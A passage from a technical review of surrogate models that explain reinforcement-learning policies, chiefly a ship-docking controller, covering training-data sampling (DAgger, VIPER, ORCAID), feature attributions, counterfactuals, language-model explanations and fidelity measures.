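When the policy stays in control, the explainer's errors cannot compound, because its commands are never sent to the ship. If the explainer is wrong in a fraction ε of the states the policy visits, it gives Tε wrong commands per episode on average, or 0.8 in the example above, however badly the policy would recover from a mistake. Plain imitation is therefore a reasonable default for an explainer, although it is risky for a controller.

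Most of the evidence for DAgger comes from surrogates that control the agent. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues removed the DAgger loop from ORCAID, the surrogate's return fell from 90 to 72 per cent of the network's on Swimmer but stayed at 92 per cent on Pendulum. They measured the effect on return and model size, but not on how well the surrogate matched the network in the states the network visits. A surrogate used only to explain the network might have lost much less on Swimmer.

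DAgger can still help an explainer by supplying unusual states. Some of the surrogate's detours will resemble what happens when wind or a faulty sensor pushes the ship off its usual route. Unusual states can also separate features that normally change together, such as the distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle. When the surrogate steers close to the quay but far from the berth, the distance to the obstacle is small while the distance to the berth is large. Such examples make the tree's equations more likely to use the same feature as the network, which matters for faithfulness.

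These states compete with ordinary ones for a limited number of leaves, so a tree that has to cover detours caused by earlier trees' mistakes has fewer leaves left for normal dockings. The detours also reflect the surrogate's own faults and may not resemble anything that wind or waves would cause. An engineer who wants unusual states can get them more directly by keeping the policy in control and disturbing the ship, or by starting it in odd positions. Al-Tamari and Kadour did something similar on the cart-pole by adding noise to the network's actions.

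### VIPER: more weight for states where mistakes are costly

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adds a weighting step to DAgger. It uses the policy's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, and V(s) is the return expected if it follows the policy from the start. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that highest value. The weight of a state is

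w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In each round, VIPER samples a training set from the collected data, with probabilities proportional to the states' weights, and fits a decision tree to that set.

Suppose the agent has two actions. In one state their Q-values are 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. In another they are 10 and −50, so the weight is 60. VIPER is 600 times as likely to draw the second state. If the data contain 600 states like the first for every one like the second, the new training set will contain roughly equal numbers of both.

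These weights suit a controller, because choosing the wrong action in the first state does almost no harm and a small tree can ignore it. It is less clear that they suit an explainer. They do favour high-stakes moments, when a crew has most reason to read the display. But a developer may be particularly interested in near-ties, for example to find out why a ship keeps turning left when turning right would be just as good. With a weight of 0.1, the tree may have learned almost nothing about that choice, and it could show the developer the wrong action and give reasons for it.

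The weights also depend on the network's estimates. If those estimates miss a danger, the Q-values will be close together and VIPER will draw few examples of the dangerous states, although a developer would most want to examine the policy there. Another weakness is that the formula uses the worst action even if the tree would never choose it. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, the state gets a weight of 60 even if the tree only confuses the first two actions.

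The docking policy has no Q-values because PPO does not require them, but Gjærum and colleagues describe a second network that estimated the value V(s) of each state s during training. An engineer could use this network and the simulator to estimate a Q-value by applying a command for one step, observing the reward r and the next state s′, and computing r + 0.99V(s′), where 0.99 is the docking agent's discount on future reward. The lowest Q-value would still be hard to find among infinitely many combinations of five commands. It would also give the engineer little information, since full thrust towards the quay is disastrous in most states nearby. Estimating the Q-value of the explainer's own command would be more useful. Subtracting it from V(s) would estimate how much reward the vessel would lose by carrying out that command instead of the policy's.

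For a policy that outputs a probability for each action, another substitute is the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities. This measures how strongly the policy favors some actions over others, but it corresponds to a difference in expected return only under certain training methods. The simplest option is to leave the weights out. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this for the ordinary decision trees they compared with ORCAID, keeping the DAgger rounds and giving the trees only the policy's actions.

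### Random sampling and the ten docking rounds

The data for the first docking tree began with random samples of the feature space. Random sampling needs no simulator and in principle leaves no region out, but dividing each of eight features into ten intervals produces 100 million combinations, and 100,000 samples can reach at most 0.1 per cent of them.

Drawing each feature separately also produces impossible states. A ship 20 metres from the berth cannot be 150 metres from the nearest obstacle, because the quay is closer than that. The network still computes a command for such a state, but it was never trained on one, so a tree fitted to that command learns something irrelevant to real docking. Gjærum and colleagues criticise SHAP and similar methods because predictions for unrealistic inputs do not represent a model fairly. The same criticism applies to a tree's training data. One solution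 is to draw only the ship's position, heading and speeds at random and let the simulator compute the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle.

After fitting a tree to the random sample, Gjærum and her co-authors let it steer the simulated ship, took further samples from episodes that ended in a crash, and fitted another tree. They did this for ten rounds and kept the tree from the ninth, which did best on separate validation data. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that DAgger also keeps the states from successful episodes.

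Crashes are a poor guide to what an explainer needs to learn. The finished tree crashed only about 3 per cent more often than the network. Gjærum and colleagues note that some starting positions may be extremely hard or even impossible, for instance if the ship starts by moving too fast towards the harbour. If the tree crashes from such a position, the network may well have crashed too, and more data from there would train the tree on a hopeless situation. Sampling only from crashes would also miss every successful docking in which the tree's commands differed widely from the network's.

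In their second study, Gjærum and colleagues dropped the rounds and let the policy dock from 1,000 different starting points. This gave them the states the policy visited without random sampling or repeated rebuilding. They also introduced the fixed order of splits in this study and credited it with the trees' better match to the network. They did not report fitting the same kind of tree to both kinds of data, so the data may also have contributed to the improvement.

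### ORCAID's clusters and noise

ORCAID clusters the states from rollouts of the policy instead of using them directly, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues were concerned that a policy visits some regions, such as those around its starting point, far more often than others. They scale each continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, then group similar states with k-means, which assigns each state to the nearest of k cluster centres. They increase k until adding clusters brings little improvement. Mountain Car needed 4 clusters and Half Cheetah 6,000.

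To make a training example, the method picks a cluster centre uniformly at random, adds random noise to its continuous features, and feeds the resulting state to the policy. A cluster of 10,000 nearly identical states therefore gets no more examples than a cluster of 50. The noise spreads the examples around each centre, so the surrogate also learns from some states it could reach by drifting off the policy's route.

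The standard deviation of the noise is 0.15 in five of the nine tasks and between 0.01 and 0.05 in the others. A standard deviation of 0.15 is 15 per cent of a feature's whole range, though Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call it small. For a docking distance that runs from 0 to 400 metres, it would be 60 metres, so adding noise to the state of a ship at the quay could produce a state in which the ship is still approaching or is on land.

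Noise of this kind can also create impossible states. In Pendulum, two features are the coordinates of the pole's tip, which is always 1 unit from the pivot. These coordinates run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.15 on the scaled features is 0.3 in the original units. Noise of that size can move the tip of an upright pole from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.3), which makes the pole 24 per cent too short. In Lunar Lander, the noise can lift the craft off the ground while the yes-or-no feature for leg contact still indicates that the leg is touching it.

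ORCAID's Pendulum surrogate nevertheless controlled the pole well, so impossible states don't necessarily ruin a controller. They may do more harm to an explanation, because an equation fitted partly to states where the pole is too short could have different coefficients from one fitted only to possible states. Engineers can avoid the problem by adding noise to the angle and recomputing the coordinates from it. If the constraints are too complicated for that, they can disturb the policy's actions and use the simulator to compute the resulting states.

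Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested how much their sampling choices mattered on two tasks. The table shows the surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's, using trees of the same depth as in their main comparison.

| Change to the sampling | Pendulum | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 90 |
| Noise of 0.05 instead of 0.15 | 90 | 89 |
| Fewer recorded steps (1,000 instead of 20,000 for Pendulum; 5,000 instead of 100,000 for Swimmer) | 84 | 82 |
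| Fewer samples drawn from the clusters (1,000 instead of 5,000; 5,000 instead of 20,000) | 76 | 72 |
| Fewer clusters (5 instead of 15; 5 instead of 100) | 68 | 70 |

The amount of noise hardly mattered, so there is little reason to risk impossible states by choosing the larger value. The number of clusters mattered most. With only five, different parts of a rollout end up in the same cluster, and the surrogate never sees examples from some of them. The experiment showed that bad clustering is harmful, but it did not include a version without noise or one trained on the unclustered rollouts, so it did not test whether good clustering is better than using the policy's visited states directly.

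In its DAgger rounds, ORCAID adds a state only if the squared difference between the two models' actions exceeds half the range of possible actions. For an action between −1 and 1, the difference has to be greater than 1, or half the range. For an action between −3 and 3, it has to be greater than about 1.7, or 29 per cent of the range, so the strictness of the rule depends on the units. In both cases, the surrogate could be wrong by a quarter of the range without the loop collecting any new examples. The rounds also stop if the surrogate's return falls, even if its match to the policy is still improving. A version adapted for an explainer should use a lower threshold and stop when the match stops improving.

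The printed algorithm could also mislead people who rebuild it. For these later rounds, it feeds the cluster centres to the policy instead of the noisy states. Followed literally, this would give each noisy state the action meant for its centre, and the surrogate would learn that the policy hardly responds to small changes. For the initial data, the main text correctly describes feeding each noisy state to the policy.

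### Using every visited state

The simplest procedure is to run the policy and train the explainer on every state it visits. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do this for policies that play the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner and for policies that control a simulated lunar lander. They run each policy for 1,000 episodes and record every state and the action the policy chose. For the Atari games, a neural network first compresses the images into 16 features. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the complete set.

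Qian and colleagues' method responds to SILVER, an earlier framework that fits a surrogate to a few states chosen near the boundary between two actions. SILVER infers the right action for each of these states from how close it lies to others, which only works when there are two actions. Qian and colleagues take every label directly from the policy, so their method can handle MsPacman's 9 actions and RoadRunner's 18. They also compute SHAP values for the recorded states, but do not use them to decide which states to keep.

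The main advantage of this method for an explainer is that the training data come from the same distribution of states on which people will use it. However, Qian and colleagues also intend their surrogates to act as policies in their own right, and the lack of DAgger rounds may have hurt their performance in that role. On the lunar lander, the linear regression crashed the craft when it took over from a PPO policy, which Qian and colleagues attribute to small errors accumulating over the episode. The sampling may not be the main cause, though, because a linear equation whose output has to be rounded to the number of an action is a poor model anyway.

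A dataset can lack variety even when it keeps every state. In both Atari games, one of the training algorithms produced policies that took the same action at every step. A surrogate can match such a policy perfectly by always predicting that action, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative. We also cannot tell from 1,000 such episodes whether any state would make the policy act differently. A docking policy that nearly always approaches from the same side could have a milder version of this problem, because the recordings would contain millions of steps but little information about the other side of the harbour.

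### Rare situations

Suppose an engineer has 100,000 recorded states, including 200 in which the ship backs away from the quay after a bad approach. Each leaf of the tree must contain at least 500 states, so those 200 have to share a leaf with at least 300 others, which make up at least 60 per cent of the data in that leaf.

Suppose the network sets a thruster to −40 kilonewtons in the 200 states and to 10 in the other 300. If the leaf contains a fixed command, the best fit is the average, −10. In the 200 states, the explainer then predicts a gentle backward push where the network commands a hard one. The error is 30 kilonewtons in each of these states, but together they add only 0.06 to the average absolute error over the whole dataset, so someone who looked only at that average would miss the problem.

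A linear equation may fit the two groups better, but not necessarily for the right reason. If the ship moves faster in one group than in the other, the equation can reproduce both commands by giving speed a large coefficient. The display would then present speed as the reason for the command, even if speed has no effect on the network's output in either situation.

Lowering the minimum to 100 states would let the rare situation have its own leaf. The docking equations are short, so 200 varied states could be enough to fit one. But if all 200 come from a single episode, they may be nearly identical, and the equation will describe that one episode. Duplicating them to reach 500 would satisfy the minimum without adding information. Recording more ordinary rollouts would work but is slow, because at the same rate of 200 in 100,000, collecting 500 examples would take 250,000 steps. Starting the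 simulator in or near the rare situation and letting the policy continue from there is quicker.

Adding rare states makes the training distribution differ from the distribution of states the policy visits. To correct for this in the average mismatch, the engineer can multiply each state's error by d_π(s)/q(s), the state's frequency under the policy divided by its frequency in the training data. If a rare situation is ten times as common in the data as in normal operation, each of its states gets a weight of one-tenth. The average then describes an ordinary docking, even though the tree learns from the extra examples.

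Gjærum and colleagues point out that the number of examples a region needs depends on how far the policy's behaviour there departs from a straight line, so taking equal numbers from every region would not be ideal either. A stretch of open water where the force simply falls with distance may need only a few dozen examples, while a small area beside the quay may need thousands.

### Keeping test episodes separate

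Consecutive states in a rollout are nearly identical. A ship that covers 400 metres in 750 steps moves about half a metre per step. If an engineer randomly assigned 80 per cent of the steps to training and the rest to testing, 96 per cent of the test states would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A tree could do well by memorising the recorded routes, so the test would not measure how well it performs on new ones.

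The remedy is to assign whole episodes to either the training set or the test set. In the second docking study, Gjærum and colleagues used rollouts from 800 starting points for training, 50 for choosing between trees, and the remaining 150 for the final test. Some overlap remains because a good policy brings ships from different starting points onto much the same final approach. Reporting results separately for the early and late parts of the test episodes would show whether the tree matches the network only where the routes have converged.

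Separate episodes are useful only if they differ. An Atari game begins the same way each time, so a deterministic policy could play the same game over and over. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) varied the start by making the policy do nothing for the first 0 to 24 steps. They recorded one game for each delay and fitted a decision tree to the policy's actions. In some experiments, they also made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the policy chose.

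The tree predicted the policy's action in 92 per cent of test states in the game Breakout without the repeats, and in 86 per cent with them. In Star Gunner, the figure fell from 87 to 74 per cent. More varied games are harder to predict, so part of the tree's success without the repeats probably came from the games being so similar. The repeats also lead the policy to learn more general behaviour, which may have made it harder to copy.

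### Deciding when there is enough data

The usual check is to fit the explainer to increasing amounts of data, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 episodes, and plot its mismatch on the same held-out episodes. If the curve has flattened, more of the same data will not help much. The engineer should draw separate curves for each command and for important situations such as the last 30 metres, because the overall average can level off while the mismatch in a rare situation is still falling.

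Comparing the errors on training and test data helps explain a disappointing result. If both are high and close together, the model is probably too small or of the wrong form, and more data will make little difference. If the training error is much lower, the model is fitting details that do not carry over to new data, and more data or fewer leaves should help. In the Lunar Lander results of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, an ordinary tree's mean squared error rose from 0.054 on training data to 0.102 on test data, while ORCAID's rose only from 0.058 to 0.071.

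Neither check can reveal a situation missing from both the training and test episodes. If something has not happened in n independent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For the 800 docking episodes used in training, that is about one docking in 267, even if the simulated starting points are typical of real use. A ferry that docks ten times a day could meet such a situation about once a month.

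## Producing explanations while the system runs

At each step, the docking simulator sends the current state to both the policy network and the explainer tree. While the thrusters carry out the network's commands, the tree applies its tests until it reaches a leaf, whose equations produce the tree's own commands. Software then calculates how much each feature contributed to the tree's commands and displays this next to the state and the network's commands. A slow explanation would reach the crew late without delaying the ship.

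### From a leaf to feature attributions

Gjærum and colleagues calculate the attribution of a feature f for one command as

attribution of f = w_f x_f / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |w₈x₈|)

where w is the feature's coefficient in the leaf's equation and x is its current value. The denominator ignores signs, so the attributions for a command always add up to 100 per cent if their signs are ignored too. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the command, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

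Here is an example with three features and invented numbers. Suppose the equation for a thruster's force in kilonewtons is

force = 0.2 × distance − 20 × speed + 0.5 × heading error + 15

and the ship is 100 metres from the berth, moving forward at 1.5 metres per second, with a heading error of −20 degrees.

| Feature | Coefficient × value | Product | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.2 × 100 | 20 | 20/60 = 33% |
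| Speed | −20 × 1.5 | −30 | −30/60 = −50% |
| Heading error | 0.5 × −20 | −10 | −10/60 = −17% |

The force is 20 − 30 − 10 + 15 = −5 kilonewtons, a gentle backward push. The display would show speed as the main influence, in the backward direction.

The formula leaves out the constant, 15, which can be misleading. If the products were 0.2, −0.3 and −0.1 and the constant were 50, the attributions would be the same, although the three features together would change the force by only 0.2 kilonewtons. If a leaf's equation is only a constant, every product is zero and the formula gives no explanation. If the constant were shown as a separate bar, the reader could at least see that the features hardly matter in that region.

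A feature whose value is zero gets no credit, however large its coefficient. This is awkward for docking, where the policy's task is to bring the two distances to the berth and the heading error to zero. In one of Gjærum and colleagues' episodes, after the ship had reached the berth, the first docking tree gave most of the credit for all five commands to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The researchers defend this result by pointing out that the distances to the berth were almost constant by then, while the obstacle's distance and direction and the ship's rate of turn were changing the most. They conclude that the changing features caused the changes in the commands and are therefore the correct explanation.

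That argument is only partly right. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, a change in its output must come from a change in its input. But when several features change at once, this does not show which of them affected the output. The formula would have given the distances to the berth little credit in any case, because they were close to zero.

The choice of zero point affects the other attributions too. For a linear equation with independent features, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the average speed in the example were 2 metres per second, speed would contribute −20 × (1.5 − 2) = +10 kilonewtons, a forward push instead of a backward one. Both answers are correct, because the ship's speed makes the force more backward than it would be if the ship were stationary, but more forward than it would be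 at the average speed. A display should show which comparison it uses.

The formula also leaves out the tests that led to the leaf. Suppose a tree tests whether the ship is within 30 metres of the berth and, if so, uses an equation in which the force is about −40 kilonewtons and varies slightly with speed. The ship brakes hard because it is close to the berth, but the formula attributes the braking entirely to speed.

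Attributions can jump when the ship crosses into another leaf's region, even if the command stays the same. Suppose the next leaf in the example has a speed coefficient of −5 and a constant of −7.5, with everything else unchanged. The force is still −5 kilonewtons, but the attribution of speed shrinks from −50 to −20 per cent. Averaging the attributions over several steps would make the display steadier but would mix explanations from different regions.

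The tree explains each of the five commands separately, although the force and angle of a stern thruster only make sense together. An engineer could instead fit the tree to the total forward push, sideways push and turning force, which can be computed from the network's commands. The explanations would then describe the thrusters' combined effect on the ship, but a developer could no longer use them to investigate a single thruster.

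### Conditions on the path

The tests on the path can themselves serve as an explanation. In their first study, Gjærum and colleagues showed the path through the tree alongside the attributions. Software can shorten the path by combining tests on the same feature. For example, "distance below 200 metres", "distance below 100 metres" and "distance above 30 metres" become "distance between 30 and 100 metres".

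These conditions show why a particular equation applies, while the attributions show how the features affect the command within that region. In the braking example, the path would show the missing reason, that the ship is within 30 metres of the berth. The path and the attributions are therefore more useful together, although a path with a dozen tests is too long to read while supervising a ship.

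### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the situation would have to differ for the policy to act differently. For a rejected loan application, a useful counterfactual names something the applicant can change, such as their savings. A robot's operator usually cannot change the state this way, so *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* argues that counterfactuals for robots should be judged by whether the alternative state is physically possible.

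The method uses the tree to find an alternative state and the network to find out what the policy would do in it:

1. List the tree's leaves by how close they are to the current leaf in the tree, starting with the current leaf itself.
2. In the first leaf on the list, search for a state that differs little from the current one, and in few features, but for which the leaf's equations give very different commands. The state has to stay within the leaf's boundaries and any known limits on the features and commands.
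3. Feed this state to the network and record its commands.
4. Show how the state and the network's commands differ from the current ones.
5. Move on to the next leaf if the user wants more explanations.

In the invented example above, reducing the speed from 1.5 to 1 metre per second would change the tree's force from −5 to +5 kilonewtons. If the network's force at the lower speed were +3 kilonewtons, the display would show +3 rather than the tree's +5. The explanation therefore describes the policy correctly even if the tree is inaccurate, which is an advantage over feature attributions.

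The tree can still pick a poor alternative state. If the network's commands barely change in that state, the explanation is true but useless, and the published algorithm does not check for this. A smaller change in the state may also have had the same effect. The counterfactual correctly describes what the network would do in two states, but not how it behaves between them.

A user can also ask why the policy chose one action instead of another. The search then looks for a nearby state in which the commands are as close as possible to the ones the user asked about. The printed formula for this search contains an error. It tells the algorithm to minimise

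|x − x′| − (Y − y′)² − the number of changed features − the number of changed commands

where x is the current state, x′ is the alternative, y′ is the tree's command in the alternative state and Y is the command the user asked about. Because of the minus signs, the algorithm would move away from the requested command and prefer to change many features. Both are the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone rebuilding the method should replace the minus signs after the first term with plus signs.

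The order of the leaves can also cause problems. The method assumes that leaves close together in the tree cover similar situations, but the tree's first test may separate two neighbouring regions. If that test is whether the ship is within 100 metres of the berth, a ship at 101 metres is very close to the regions on the other side, but the algorithm would search every leaf on the ship's side first.

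The researchers timed the method on a laptop processor, using 250 states for each of two tasks. An explanation took an average of 0.036 seconds for docking, with a tree of 312 leaves, and 0.21 seconds for Pendulum, with a tree of 220 leaves. They argue that this is fast enough for live use because people take longer to read an explanation. They also write that ordering the leaves takes the most time, but this does not explain why the method was about six times as fast with the larger tree. They give only averages, so an engineer would still need to measure the slowest cases.

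Some alternative states were physically impossible. In Pendulum, the search could give the pole the wrong length, as the noise in ORCAID's training data also did. The preference for changing few features makes this error more likely, because it favours changing only one of the tip's two coordinates. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with the pole's angle and built a new tree, every alternative state was physically possible.

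Docking is harder to fix because changing the ship's position also changes the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Engineers can add such relationships to the search as constraints, but they may not know all of them, and the constraints may slow the search.

Counterfactuals can also help developers find weak spots in a policy. If a tiny change in the state leads to very different commands, the ship may be in a situation that requires precise manoeuvres, or the policy may be unstable there.

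### One display for developers and another for seafarers

Gjærum and colleagues designed two displays because the people who develop the policy and those who supervise the ship need explanations for different purposes.

The developer's display has three sets of plots, which show the feature attributions, the state and the commands at every step of an episode. Shading marks the difference between the network's commands and the tree's. Developers work in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and can spend an hour studying a few seconds of docking. They also look for unusual situations in which the policy might fail, so they benefit from the full detail.

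A seafarer has to decide quickly whether to take over from the policy, and a wrong decision could damage the ship or injure the crew. Seafarers know how ships behave but may have little experience analysing data. They also have to watch other instruments and the water, so a display with eight attributions for each of five commands could overwhelm them.

The seafarer's display shows a picture of the ship in the harbour, with the thruster commands and the total forces drawn on it. Beside the picture, four bars show the importance of the distance to the berth, the ship's velocity, the nearest obstacle and the heading. To calculate the bars, the software adds up the absolute values of each feature's attributions across the five commands and combines related features. The velocity bar, for example, covers forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn.

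Merging the features makes the display easier to read but distorts it in two ways. The velocity bar combines three features and the heading bar only one, so if all eight features were equally important, velocity would appear three times as important as heading. The angle of a thruster that is producing no force also counts as much as any other command. Engineers could reduce the second distortion by weighting each command by its effect on the ship.

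A seafarer also cannot tell from the bars whether anything is wrong. Gjærum and colleagues point out that a high bar for velocity means that velocity strongly influenced the commands, not that the ship is moving fast. Without a plus or minus sign, the bar does not show whether velocity made the ship push forwards or backwards. The arrows showing the forces on the ship may be more useful than the bars for deciding whether to take over.

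Gjærum and colleagues proposed both displays without first testing them with users. They recommend that developers and seafarers evaluate how efficiently the displays convey information and how they affect trust in the system.

### Sentences built from rules

Some people may find a sentence easier to understand than a set of bars. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate to produce written explanations for two unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston. A commercial system controlled the boats by switching between six behaviours, such as surveying an area, travelling and avoiding an obstacle. It was not a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning.

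The researchers trained a decision tree on 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions. The tree used five features, including the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, to predict which behaviour was active. SHAP then estimated how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The software recorded the boat's identity, its behaviour, the cause of that behaviour and the time, and a rule-based program turned this record into a sentence. The researchers designed the system to explain why a boat was doing something, why it had changed its plan, and what it would do in a different situation.

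The tree predicted the right behaviour in 90 per cent of the simulated examples, about the same as a neural network trained on the same data. In a trial with real boats, it was right in 99 per cent of 1,331 examples. The trial did not include the "hold position" behaviour, which the tree had sometimes confused with others in the simulations, so the higher figure does not mean that the real world was easier to explain.

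One of the four published explanations is false because the tree did not detect that the boat had started its survey. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that such errors occur because the controller uses information that the tree does not receive, a problem that more training data would not solve.

Their examples also show that a readable model's prediction can be explained in more than one way. In the false explanation, the path through the tree tested three features, but SHAP attributed the prediction entirely to the current objective. The two methods explain different things, so engineers have to choose which one the sentence will report. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the explanations only informally and left a proper user study for later.

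### Sentences written by a language model

Rule-based sentences tend to be repetitive and may mention every condition on the path, including unhelpful ones. A large language model can select the relevant conditions, describe them more naturally and answer follow-up questions. But it can add reasons that did not come from the tree.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, tested this approach in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a grid of 20 rooms. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agents. For each action they wanted to explain, they translated the path through the tree into text and gave it to GPT-4, together with a description of the task and some example explanations.

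Thirty-two participants each compared explanations for ten actions. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to ones filled in from templates, and they did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. GPT-4 and the expert tended to mention the same features, while the templates often included less useful ones, such as something not being in a room. However, participants chose the explanation that seemed most helpful for understanding the action. An explanation can seem helpful because it gives the reason a person would have had, even if the agent acted for a different one.

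Zhang and colleagues also counted false statements and unfounded assumptions in 30 explanations. GPT-4 produced significantly fewer of them when it received the path than when it received five examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about its behaviour. In a separate five-person study, participants found asking follow-up questions helpful when the agent behaved inefficiently, but mostly not when it did what they expected.

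One published conversation shows how an error could arise. A user asks why the medic ignored a victim in a nearby room. GPT-4 answers that either the victim was missing from the observation or the medic did not take the victim into account, and suggests that the medic's decision-making may be flawed. The prompt had encouraged this reasoning with a statement that information missing from the path might be unimportant to the agent. But a small tree can leave out a feature that the policy uses, for example because another feature usually changes with it. The language model could then attribute to the policy a flaw that exists only in the tree.

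Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured whether the explanations identified what the agent was doing in a longer paper, *Understanding Your Agent*. The table shows the results for agents that explored every room before going back to clear rubble or treat victims. Each cell gives the percentage of explanations that identified this strategy, then the percentage that identified the agent's specific goal, such as reaching a particular room. Each percentage is based on 20 explanations. In the "ambiguous" situations, an agent that dealt with rubble and victims immediately would have made the same move.

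| What the language model received | Goal several steps away | Goal one step away | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90 / 25 | 100 / 70 | 90 / 35 |
| Examples of behaviour | 40 / 5 | 70 / 95 | 0 / 0 |
| Neither | 20 / 15 | 40 / 90 | 0 / 0 |

Without the path, the language model tended to explain the agent's behavior as if the agent dealt with rubble and victims as soon as it found them. These agents did not work that way, although it would be a sensible way to do the task. The path largely corrected this mistake, but most explanations still got the specific goal wrong unless the agent was one step away from it. For goals one step away, explanations were less accurate with the path than with the other two methods, although the researchers write that the path was better in every category except one involving a different strategy.

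Readers may not notice such errors. Zhang and colleagues report that non-experts struggled to identify invented facts. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that invented content generally did not correlate with how helpful people found an explanation or how well they predicted the agent's actions. High user ratings are therefore not evidence that an explanation's reasons are real.

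### Giving the language model the policy's own attributions

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) calculated feature attributions directly from the policy network instead of from a surrogate, which avoided the surrogate's errors. They used Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from a baseline to the current state and adds up each feature's effect along the way. They then gave a language model the state, the action, the attributions and a description of how the environment works.

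The researchers tested seven language models on 15 states each from cart-pole and Lunar Lander. They scored every explanation by hand from 0 to 2 for soundness. A sound explanation described the action's effects correctly and linked them to the agent's goal. A typical unsound explanation was that the lander had fired its left engine to correct a tilt, when that engine would make the tilt worse. The prompt included a specific warning about this mistake.

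The table shows the average soundness scores for Lunar Lander. "Refined" explanations went through four rounds in which the model criticised, rewrote and scored its own work. For the "fine-tuned" results, the researchers trained the model further on examples that another language model had written and people had checked, 500 for each task.

| Language model | Single prompt | Refined | Fine-tuned |
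|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

With a single prompt, between 27 and 42 per cent of the explanations from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama model were wrong, as were more than 63 per cent of those from each of the two smaller Llama models. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have very different error rates. o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, had near-perfect results, which already suggested that stronger models could avoid most of these mistakes on simple tasks.

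Refinement takes 16 calls to the language model for each explanation, which Belouadah and colleagues consider a problem for real-time use. A small fine-tuned model needs only one call and performed almost as well, so it looks like the better choice for a live system. Even then, generating text at every step makes little sense. On a ship, the system could generate an explanation when the crew asks for one or when the policy starts a new manoeuvre, and mark it with the time of the state it describes.

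A high score does not prove that an explanation gives the actual reason for the policy's action. The researchers also scored whether each explanation mentioned the features with the largest attributions, but attributions only show which features influenced an action. If the explanation adds that the lander fired an engine "to land safely", the language model took that purpose from the task description. The policy may have learned to fire the engine in that state for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a quirk of the reward.

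Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could check the explanations automatically. Three models scored each explanation, and the majority decided. The resulting soundness scores matched the human scores in 76 per cent of cases, but 75 per cent of the explanations were fully sound, so giving every explanation the top score would have done almost as well. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.63 for soundness, although the abstract reports 0.77.

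The automatic judges recognised only 66 per cent of the unsound explanations. When the researchers added more explanations with deliberate errors, the figure rose to 80 per cent. The judges also tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly correct. If a live system used them as a filter, a fifth to a third of the unsound explanations could still reach the crew, who would have no obvious way of spotting them.

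## Measuring how closely the explainer matches the policy

The basic test of fidelity is to compare the explainer's output with the policy's in every state the policy visits while it is in control. If the docking tree computes a backward push while the network pushes forward, the crew will read an explanation of an action the ship is not taking.

For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the simplest measure is *action agreement*, the share of tested states in which both models choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies it to decision trees that imitate a team of communicating agents, using 20,000 held-out pairs of states and actions. If agreement were 90 per cent and the states were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. But the training data contained 100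 pairs per episode, and if the held-out data did too, the 20,000 pairs came from only 200 episodes. If a tree tends to agree or disagree with the policy for whole episodes, the margin could be as wide as 4 points.

Continuous commands almost never match exactly, so engineers average the size of the differences. Suppose the network sets a thruster to 10, 20, −5 and 0 kilonewtons in four states, and the tree computes 12, 20, −1 and −2. The differences are 2, 0, 4 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 2 kilonewtons. The mean squared error is 6, and two-thirds of it comes from the difference of 4, so squared error is the better measure for someone worried about large mistakes.

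Al-Tamari and Kadour report the mean squared error along with what they call an "R² correlation score". Correlation and R² are different measures, and correlation is less strict. If a policy pushes with strengths of −2, 0 and 2 and a surrogate computes −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the surrogate's three pushes are half as strong as the policy's. R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a model that always predicts the policy's average push, is 0.75.

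Engineers can also let the surrogate control the system and compare its path or return with the policy's. This tests whether the surrogate could replace the policy, but it is less useful for judging an explainer, which never controls the system.

### Errors in the docking commands

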